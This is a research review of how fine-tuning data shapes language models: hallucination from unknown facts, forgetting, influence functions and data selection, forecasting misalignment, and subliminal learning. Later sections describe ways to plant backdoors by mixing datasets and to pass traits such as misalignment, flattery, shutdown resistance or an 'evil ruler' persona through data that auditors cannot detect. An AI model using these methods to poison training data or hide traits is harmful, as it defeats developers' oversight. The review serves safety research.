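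With early stopping, a model trained only on MaybeKnown facts answered 43.6% of all test questions correctly, against 40.5% for one trained only on HighlyKnown facts, the most familiar category. The MaybeKnown model's advantage was largest on MaybeKnown questions.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with real instruction data and long answers. They split each training response into individual claims, checked which ones the base model could recall, and varied the share of known claims. Each version of the data had the same number of training examples, including 302 refusals. The trained models then wrote biographies of 500 people.

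| Known claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training on known claims made the biographies more accurate, but largely by making the model more cautious. It refused far more often and stated fewer correct facts in total. Training on a mix in which half the claims were unknown lowered accuracy as much as training on unknown claims alone, whereas in the regression by Gekhman and colleagues accuracy fell steadily as the share of unknown claims rose.

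The result also depended on how Becker and colleagues measured the prior. After ordinary fine-tuning, 36.0% of the claims in the model's biographies were correct. Removing claims with a low token probability from the training data raised this to 45.1%, and removing claims the model could not recall when questioned raised it to 56.2%, again with many more refusals. Replacing the training responses with the base model's own gave 34.0%. Such responses are close to the prior, but they can contain the model's errors.

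### Why learning new facts damages old ones

After fine-tuning, a model could answer old questions wrongly because it has learned to answer even when it lacks the relevant facts, because it has run out of room to store facts, or because new facts interfere with similar old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, designed experiments to separate these explanations.

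They first reproduced the damage in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

Next, they taught the model up to a million invented facts, each placing a made-up location in a real country. Some locations had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million facts, the name-like locations lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points from its peak, and the random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. If the damage had come from a lack of room in the model or a learned habit of answering regardless of knowledge,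 it would have been similar for both kinds.

Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens with pieces of random identifiers. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the damage increased with the names' similarity to real cities, measured as the cosine between their internal vectors in the base model.

| Made-up locations | Similarity to real cities | Drop on known facts |
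|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names built from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

They explain this with a model of memory in which each subject has a vector $k$, its key, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. If the model learns answer $a$ for a new subject, the score of answer $y$ for an old subject changes by

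$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. This has the same form as Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, with $u_a - \bar{u}$ as the residual and the overlap between keys as the similarity term. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece too. An old fact is safer if the model gave its answer a wide lead over the alternatives.

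These experiments suggest that surprise alone doesn't explain the damage, since a random identifier gives the model no information about the country and still does little damage. But the comparison doesn't hold surprise exactly constant, because "Bergadena" may suggest Italy, which would make "Greece" more surprising than after a random identifier.

Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation as a remedy. They trained the model on known facts for one pass to teach it the format, and kept a frozen copy. They then trained on known and new facts together, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the frozen copy's predictions and the current model's. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the parameters did not achieve this. A developer who doesn't want the model to learn new facts can train only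 the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. When they did this, the model learned the format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%.

Both remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. Accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation scored slightly higher than standard fine-tuning on following instructions, and attention-only training scored slightly lower.

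Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose a different mechanism. They taught models facts about invented people and found that learning unknown facts weakened the models' attention to the person's name in a question. Even a few unknown facts did severe damage if the training data contained no known facts of the same kind, such as university degrees. The presence of known facts of that kind mattered more than the overall share of unknown facts. Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored much of the attention and accuracy.

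The two explanations may be compatible. In the experiments by Dang and colleagues, damage spread between similarly worded contexts, a pattern that resembles the overlap effect. But changes to the attention layers cannot be the only cause of weakened attention. When Kaplan and colleagues froze those layers and trained the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, the model forgot as much as under standard fine-tuning. The feed-forward layers could still weaken attention indirectly by changing its inputs. The many refusals in the biography experiment suggest that a learned habit of answering also plays a part in long answers.

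### Which examples the model later forgets

Training on an improbable example can damage what the model already knew, and later training can erase the example. High surprisal raises the risk of both problems, but they have different remedies. Researchers can measure the damage by testing old knowledge after the model learns the example, and the erasure by training the model on something else and then testing the example.

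Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove an upper limit on how much a single training step can damage old knowledge. When steps are small, the loss on old tasks can rise by at most roughly a constant times $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the average loss on the current batch. A surprising batch can therefore do more harm, but won't necessarily do so. Their method lowers the learning rate when recent losses are high and raises it as they fall.

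The new method was tested by teaching Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%, but lowered the average score on four general benchmarks by 9.6 points. The new method reached 83.3% with no drop in the benchmark average. Three methods that mask or down-weight improbable tokens also did much less damage than standard fine-tuning, but they reached only 53.8% to 62.5% on the new facts. Improbable tokens carry most of the new information, so masking or down-weighting them protects old knowledge largely by preventing the model from learning.

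In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied which fine-tuning examples a model forgets when it is trained further. They took the supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B, whose base model is also public, and trained it on 52 million tokens of chemistry text. They then measured how much its loss had risen on 50,000 of its earlier fine-tuning examples. The higher an example's loss under the base model, the more the fine-tuned model forgot it. Among examples that the fine-tuned model predicted equally well, it forgot those familiar to the base model about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. The pattern also held within individual sources of data.

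Matching the examples in this way leaves one ambiguity. If two examples have the same loss after fine-tuning, the model improved more on the one that started with the higher loss. If it later forgets the same fraction of its improvement on each, its loss will rise more on that example.

Feng and colleagues also controlled familiarity themselves in experiments, mostly with a 135-million-parameter model. They mixed some music texts into pre-training, then trained the model on music until it stopped improving, and finally on chemistry. Early exposure barely changed the loss on music texts immediately after the music training, but models with more of it retained more after the chemistry training. Even when the total amount of music text was fixed, retention was better with some of it in pre-training than with all of it afterwards. Their explanation, which they prove for a simple linear network,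 is that early exposure gives the model separate features for music. Without them, the model has to adapt features it also uses for other text, and later training overwrites those. In a billion-parameter model, early exposure again improved retention of music texts, but in one test with general instruction data it made no noticeable difference to how much of that data the model retained at a given level of performance on the new task.

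## Tracing and forecasting the effects of training data

Developers often notice a behaviour only after training and then want to know which examples caused it. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the two versions, but testing a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions use one trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example.

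### Influence functions

The estimate assumes a model that has finished training, so the gradients of all the training examples balance and the parameters no longer move. Giving one example $z$ slightly more weight upsets the balance, and the parameters shift until the other examples restore it. The influence of $z$ on a test response $z'$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

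Here $L$ is the loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, which determines how far the parameters shift. Giving $z$ extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the loss on $z'$ by about $-\epsilon\,\mathcal{I}$, so a positive score means that the training example makes the test response more likely.

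For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 49 billion billion entries. Some methods approximate it with much smaller matrices. Others leave it out and use the dot product of the two gradients, $\nabla L(z') \cdot \nabla L(z)$, usually after compressing each gradient with a random projection that roughly preserves dot products. For single tokens, this dot product equals $r(x', y')^\top K(x', x)\, r(x, y)$, where $K$ is the similarity term from Ren and Sutherland's decomposition and each $r$ is a residual. A training example can score highly because it affects the same parameters as the test response, because it is surprising, or for both reasons.

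The theory fits language models poorly. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that it assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. Random variation between training runs can also hide the effect of removing one example. To test the scores directly, they trained small models on text with and without a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and checked whether the scores identified the examples containing it. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but some did not contain the property.

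### Why surprising examples get high scores

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose one training example has a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.1 with the test gradient, while another has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.8. If the test gradient has length 1, the first example scores 5 and the second scores 4, so the first ranks higher even though its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the test gradient.

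In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this bias in an image classifier. For each of 10,000 test images, they found the five training images with the highest influence. The same images often recurred, so the lists contained only 4,869 different images, and the classifier gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. They then divided each influence score by a measure of how much the training image changes the model overall. The new lists contained about 26,430 different images, whose labels had an average probability of 0.928.

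Surprising examples do have large effects, as the uncorrected scores indicated. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked example for a prediction and retrained the model. The parameters changed about ten times as much when the uncorrected score had chosen the example as when the corrected score had. But surprising examples affect so many predictions that they explain little about any particular one.

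In language model data, the bias can give useless examples high scores. Wang and colleagues found a training example that asks for help with a television comedy and has only a placeholder as its response. Its uncorrected influence score put it in the top 0.004% of the data. The usual correction divides the score by the lengths of both gradients, leaving only the cosine of the angle between them, but this still put the example in the top 1.7%.

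### How DRIFT selects training data

Wang and colleagues designed DRIFT to improve a model that has already finished fine-tuning, by training it further on the most useful part of the same data. The method has five steps:

1. Sample the model's own answers to validation questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. Olmo3 gave 32 answers per question and OpenR1-Distill gave eight.
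2. Check each answer automatically, and give it a weight of +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is not.
3. Average the weighted gradients for each subject, and take the dot product of this average with the gradient of every training example.
4. Remove the dependence on gradient size, then add up the scores for the four subjects.
5. Train the model further on the top tenth of the examples.

For the fourth step, Wang and colleagues fit a line to the logarithms of the scores and gradient lengths. If the slope is $\beta$, the corrected score is

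$$\tilde{S} = \frac{S}{\|g\|^{\beta}}$$

where $S$ is the original score and $g$ is the gradient of the training example. Using the cosine amounts to assuming that $\beta$ is 1. It was close to 1 for OpenR1-Distill but between 2.0 and 2.3 for Olmo3. With a slope of 2, an example whose gradient is ten times longer typically scores a hundred times higher, so the cosine would leave it with a tenfold advantage. The fitted correction moved the placeholder out of the selected tenth, to the top 25%.

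The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Every method except training on the model's own answers selected a tenth of the original data.

| Training data | Olmo3 | OpenR1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.17% | 57.23% |
| Random selection | 38.88% | 57.40% |
| Model's own correct answers | 37.72% | 49.33% |
| Similar word patterns (DSIR) | 34.36% | 56.24% |
| Similar internal representations (RDS) | 38.92% | 57.63% |
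| Keyword search (BM25) | 39.59% | 57.32% |
| Text quality ratings (QuRating) | 39.53% | 57.78% |
| Gradient cosine (LESS) | 37.43% | 57.28% |
| Standard influence functions | 38.73% | 57.85% |
| DRIFT | 40.12% | 58.66% |

DRIFT had the best average for both models, but it improved them by only 0.95 and 1.43 percentage points. Standard influence functions did worse than keyword search on Olmo3.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain comes from using the model's own answers as targets. With one reference answer per question, average accuracy was 38.66% for Olmo3 and 57.66% for OpenR1-Distill. Replacing the reference with one of the model's own correct answers raised accuracy to 39.35% and 57.87%. That increase is about half of the full method's gain over the reference answer for Olmo3, but only a fifth for OpenR1-Distill. The rest of the gain came from using more answers and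 counting the incorrect ones negatively.

The signs are essential. When incorrect answers also counted positively, Olmo3 scored 38.86%, about the same as with random selection. This fits the theory, since the expected update from a model's own unselected samples is zero. Without the signs, the average gradient doesn't indicate which answers were correct.

Correcting for gradient size also helped, but the cosine provided most of the gain. Olmo3 scored 39.26% with no correction, 39.98% with the cosine and 40.12% with the fitted slope. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

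### Similar gradients can reflect similar formats

The model's own answers may work better as targets than reference answers, both because they keep the parameter changes small and because gradients are sensitive to style and format, which differ in the reference answers.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested the effect of format by putting questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, including yes or no, lettered choices, and structured data. After a correction for noise, the cosine similarity between gradients was about 0.4 for different benchmarks in the same kind of format, and near zero for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. The gradients covered only the answers, most of which were a single letter or word, so the subject matter had little chance to show. Longer answers might give a different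 result.

Kim and colleagues also found signs of the problem in data that LESS had selected. When the target was a multiple-choice knowledge test, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the full dataset. These examples may still help the model on that test, which requires the same answer format, but their higher frequency doesn't show that the selected data teaches relevant knowledge.

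Comparing good and bad answers from the same model reduces this problem, because whatever they have in common tends to cancel. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used such a comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in general. They fine-tuned Olmo3 on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice and sampled ten answers to each of 44 test questions. A judge model graded the answers, and they weighted each answer by its grade relative to the average for that question.

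They then removed a fifth of the training examples and retrained the model twelve times for each version. The original model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing random examples barely changed this. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. An example's surprisal did not predict these effects well, and an obvious label could not explain them either, because all of the examples were bad advice. The most influential examples also varied between models, and filtering worked best when the scores came from the model being retrained.

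### Rewriting influential examples works better than reweighting them

Influence functions are meant to predict how a model would change if a training example got more or less weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues found that influence rankings were more useful for choosing which responses to rewrite than for choosing which examples to reweight. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied how often each declined to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they ranked the training examples by their influence on this behaviour and took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses, then retrained from the same starting point.

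Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses shifted the behaviour in the direction the new responses favoured, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

The pattern was similar for how often a 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests. The next table gives the model's scores on the benchmark HarmBench, where it scored 0.841 with unchanged data. The influential examples are those that the ranking predicted would most encourage refusal.

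| Change to the examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Rewriting responses to comply had by far the largest effect. However, on another benchmark of harmful requests, rewriting influential examples this way led to almost the same score as rewriting random ones (0.334 and 0.346). Rewriting influential examples to refuse also made the model refuse too much. Its score on XSTest, where overcautious models do badly, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

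Deletion may do little because training on the remaining data produces the same behaviour, while a rewritten response adds something new. The two deletion experiments also differ in scale, since Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of a narrow dataset and Luo and colleagues removed 2.5% of a broad one. Successful rewriting suggests that the rankings can be used to find prompts where a new response has a large effect on the behaviour, but it does not confirm the original influence estimates, because a new response produces a different gradient.

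### Datasets with unexpected side effects

Influence functions require a trained model, so a developer who wants to avoid a bad training run has to make predictions from the data. To study such predictions, Ye and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, assembled 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets with unexpected side effects. The datasets cover eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if in the nineteenth century. Ye and colleagues define three properties for them:

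- Elicitation is how often the model shows the behaviour after fine-tuning, as graded by a language model. To qualify, a dataset must raise the rate above the range of uncertainty around the original model's rate.
- Naturalness is a rating based on comparisons in which a language model picks the dataset that looks more like real training data.
- Surprisingness is how badly other language models, called auditors, predict the behaviour from the data. In the multiple-choice version, it is the fraction of three auditors that fail to pick the target behaviour from a list.

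Surprisingness depends on the auditors, not on the model being trained, so the collection does not show whether high-surprisal data cause more side effects.

Most of the side effects also appeared in other models. Ye and colleagues had searched for the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also increased the target behaviour in all five other models tested. The figure was 84% for datasets whose behaviour all the auditors identified and 53% for datasets whose behaviour no auditor identified. Some side effects were small, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training.

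In the test on 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers made 168 predictions and scored 63%, while the language model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%. A prediction counted as correct if it named any behaviour that the dataset induces. Most datasets induce several, so random guessing would score 50%. When only the target behaviour counts as correct, the researchers' score is 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol's is 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight behaviours.

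The broader scoring rule inflates both results. About 67% of the datasets in the test made models resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually gave that answer when it missed the target behaviour. Its 57% score on the target behaviour alone is better evidence that it could predict specific effects from the text.

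### Forecasting misalignment before training

A developer also needs to know whether a dataset will cause a problem. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each asks whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase one kind of failure by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless fine-tuning does. To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of failure, each with one misaligned option. They reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the test set.

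The main metric was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. These results are much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol's on the side-effects collection, but the tasks differ, since every dataset in that collection had side effects and only about 22% of the test cases here did.

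Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by combining four signals in a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that outputs a probability:

- how often this kind of failure had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the data push towards this failure, as rated by a language model that searches the dataset and reports on it
- the highest such rating for any of the failures, as a measure of a general push towards misbehaviour
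- how often the model chose the misaligned option before training

The combined forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801 and an accuracy of 69.7% on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. It relied mostly on the general push towards misbehaviour. The fourth signal, the only one that depends on the model being trained, had an AUROC of 0.410 on its own.

In this benchmark, the content of the data was therefore a better guide than the model's prior tendency to misbehave. But that tendency is only a narrow part of the prior. The forecaster did not use the probabilities the model assigned to the training responses, so the result doesn't show whether surprisal would improve the forecasts.

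Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect rows from ordinary chat data before fine-tuning. The resulting models showed less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than models trained on the full data. The results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of random rows, and the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

### When examples change each other's effects

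Logit-linear selection, which picks rows by their log-probability contrast, produces a trait by combining many weak signals into a strong one. In principle, a score for each example can capture this, because the total effect is roughly the sum of the individual effects. Such scores fail when an example's effect depends on the other examples. For example, if a dataset contains two copies of the only text that teaches some fact, removing either copy changes little, so each gets a low score, even though the model wouldn't learn the fact if both were removed.

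Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding harmless data can strengthen the effect of harmful data. Some training examples had little effect on their own but created a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same task. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain feature. In one harmless case, the examples paired a user's name with outdated names for birds. Models trained only on these examples rarely answered other questions in a nineteenth-century style. After the researchers added examples that paired other users with modern bird names, the models usually adopted that style when the first user's name appeared, but rarely otherwise.

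Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the first set of examples, the task and the name always occur together, so the data cannot show which goes with the old-fashioned style. Training mostly links the style to the task, which has little effect on unrelated questions. The clean examples contain the same task without the style, so the name becomes the better predictor of the style. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the original ones, and in some experiments a large enough set of the original examples created the backdoor by itself. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and an image classifier, so the effect may differ in larger models. But the finding means that checking a dataset in isolation can miss behaviour that appears once a developer mixes in other data.

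Surprisal would be particularly poor at predicting this interaction. In most of the experiments with language models, the original model had written the clean examples, so training on them alone would barely change it on average. But once the other examples have altered the model, the clean ones no longer match what it would produce. Training on them can then move its behaviour back towards the original on prompts without the special feature, while leaving the change in place on prompts that contain it.

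## Signals that show only in log-probability contrasts

Training a model on its own text barely changes it on average, but this no longer holds if the model wrote the text under a different system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to tell a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that were plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on them without the system prompt. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. In this effect, called subliminal learning, a teacher passes a trait to a student through data that does not mention the trait.

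Cloud and colleagues compared the student with the original model and with a second student trained on numbers the model wrote without the owl prompt. These comparisons showed that fine-tuning on numbers in general doesn't explain the change. The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with code or written-out reasoning in place of numbers. In one experiment, a misaligned teacher solved math problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student trained on it still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the traits by reading the data.

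### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough step of gradient descent on a teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about, if both started from the same parameters. The residual shows why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small vector $\delta$. On a given prompt, this changes the logits by $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix from Ren and Sutherland's decomposition that links parameters to logits. The average residual on the teacher's text, $q - p$, is then about $\Sigma J\delta$, with $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. The training step $\Delta\theta$ is $\eta J^\top \Sigma J \delta$, and its overlap with $\delta$ is

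$$\langle \delta, \Delta\theta \rangle \approx \eta\,(J\delta)^\top \Sigma\,(J\delta) = \eta\,\mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p}\big[(J\delta)_v\big] \ge 0$$

A variance cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher unless the two already give the same probabilities on that prompt. If the models started from different points, one $J$ would be the teacher's and the other the student's, and the product could be positive or negative.

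The theorem doesn't quite cover the owl experiment, because the teacher and student had the same parameters and differed only in their prompts. It also guarantees only some movement towards the teacher, which may not include a preference for owls.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts report that a prompt to love animals leaves a small but measurable trace in the number lists Qwen2.5-7B generates under it. The lists had an average surprisal of 0.516 nats per token under the model's default prompt and 0.410 under the prompt that had produced them. The love of animals can't be detected from the first figure alone. The difference of 0.106 nats means that the animal prompt makes a typical token about 11% more probable. Over 30 tokens the difference adds up to 3.2 nats, which makes the whole sequence about 24 times more probable.

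### System prompts as directions

This difference is the log-probability contrast. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how it could change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. They assume that each system prompt $s$ has a vector $\phi(s)$, that each pair of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ has a vector $\psi(x, y)$, and that the log-probability is roughly the inner product of the two:

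$$\log p(y \mid s, x) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x, y) \rangle$$

The vectors have about 10,000 entries, far fewer than the number of possible prompts and responses. In lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li (2026) cite measurements that support the assumption. Across a range of language models, the approximation error fell steadily as the vectors got longer. The structure was absent in untrained models and emerged during pre-training.

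Subtracting the log-probability without a system prompt, written $\varnothing$, gives the contrast:

$$\log p(y \mid s, x) - \log p(y \mid x) \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing), \psi(x, y) \rangle$$

A system prompt therefore corresponds to a direction, $v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, and a response has a positive contrast if its vector points partly along $v_s$. Text from a prompted teacher has a positive contrast on average, because the expected contrast is the KL divergence between the model with the prompt and the model without it. Syla and Li's working hypothesis is that fine-tuning leaves the $\psi$ vectors almost unchanged and mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default behaviour, in a direction largely determined by the sum of the training examples' vectors. If that sum points along $v_s$, the model would start to behave as if it had the system prompt.

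The sum can point strongly along $v_s$ even if no single example does. Suppose each example's vector has length 1, with a component of 0.01 along $v_s$ and the rest in a random direction. For $n$ examples, the components along $v_s$ add up to $0.01n$, while the random parts largely cancel and reach a length of about $\sqrt{n}$. The cosine between the sum and $v_s$ is 0.10 for 100 examples, 0.71 for 10,000 and 0.995 for a million. Repeating the same 100 examples would leave the cosine at 0.10, because every copy has the same random part.

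### Selecting preference pairs

If this account is right, nobody needs a teacher to write new data, since any large dataset will contain examples that happen to point along $v_s$. Logit-linear selection finds them. It scores pairs of responses from an existing preference dataset by

$$w = \big[\log p(y^+ \mid s, x) - \log p(y^- \mid s, x)\big] - \big[\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

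where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the chosen response leads by 3 nats with the system prompt and by 1 nat without it, the score is 2, and the prompt has multiplied the odds in its favour by about 7.4. A pair in which the chosen response trails by 1 nat with the prompt and by 3 without it also scores 2.

The method then divides each score by the length of the response, drops pairs with negative scores and keeps the highest-scoring fraction (*Subliminal Effects*, Stanford seminar slides, 2026). The student trains on these pairs with DPO, without the system prompt. Aden-Ali and colleagues prefer pairs to single responses because supervised datasets are often less diverse and their examples tend to point towards some other behaviour as well. It is still possible to select from supervised data, as Ye and colleagues did in their search for datasets with side effects.

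*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes three sets of experiments. In each, the researchers used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset, and kept the top tenth.

For animal preferences, the system prompt told the model to love an animal and bring it up in everything it wrote. The researchers removed every pair that mentioned the animal, then counted how often students mentioned it in answers to ten general-knowledge questions. One student, writing about household budgets, compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. For response language, the prompt demanded answers in a particular language. The researchers kept only English pairs, but students still learned to answer in the language the prompt demanded. For persona, the prompt described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity.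 When asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom, one student said it would punish dissent harshly.

The account predicts that selected data will also work on other models if their $\psi$ vectors are similar. Students from other model families did acquire the animal preferences and the ruler's persona. In a similar test, Hu and colleagues used a smaller selector, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to transmit either flattery or misalignment. They cut every response to its first 20 tokens. All five students, including four models other than the selector, showed more of the trait than before training, and more than students trained on randomly chosen pairs.

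A theorem gives partial support. It shows that training on the selected pairs shifts the student's preferences between responses in a way that correlates with the shift the system prompt would cause, provided the selector is close to the student's starting model and the inner-product assumption holds. The theorem doesn't cover students from a different model family than the selector, and the correlation may be too weak to show in behaviour.

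### Which tokens carry the signal

The log-linear account treats each response as a whole, but the signal might lie in particular tokens. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues) proposes that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A teacher that loves owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would become more likely to write "owl".

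Schrodi and others excluded entangled tokens from training and found that preferences still transferred, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). Schrodi's group traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. At other positions, the teachers would most likely write the same token, which gives the student little evidence about its teacher's bias.

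Divergence tokens and entangled tokens both seem to matter. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions transferred in seven of eight models, by up to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its size, which was within the noise, but entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), removing the tokens entangled with the trait made transfer collapse. The paper argues that the carrier depends on the signal and leaves open how much each kind of token contributes.

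In some models, much of the transfer does not depend on the order of the numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers. They then took answers from the untouched model and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts. In Pythia-160M, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, but in OLMo-1B they produced only 5% to 36%. Earlier researchers who shuffled a teacher's numbers in larger, instruction-tuned models had also lost most of the effect.

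### A direction inside the model

None of this explains how training on numbers gives a student a preference. Blank and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour towards a trait when added to its internal activations. They measured the average shifts that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations and that fine-tuning caused in the student's. The two shifts became closely aligned during training, whereas for students trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity with the teacher's shift stayed at about 0.1.

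Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher generated the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, even with the system prompt in place. Adding the vector without any system prompt produced numbers that passed on the trait. Reversing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed over half of its new preference, so the vector accounts for much of the effect but not all.

Steering also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, steering success and subliminal learning success had a correlation of 0.752. Steering never produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and neither did training. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, students learned those vectors too but acquired no recognizable trait.

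The steering account and the log-linear account both treat a system prompt as a direction. Blank and colleagues place it in the activations of one model, whereas Aden-Ali and colleagues place it in a space that different models approximately share. The steering account therefore predicts poor transfer between models. In line with this, vectors from OLMo-3-7B made Qwen's number lists harder for OLMo to predict.

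Other results fit less well with a single direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students of prompted teachers have qualitatively different activations from students of steered teachers, so the data must carry finer detail about the teacher than a broad trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) switched the student's learned changes on and off at individual tokens and found that most of the effect came from the word "Qwen" in the default system prompt, which was present in both training and testing.

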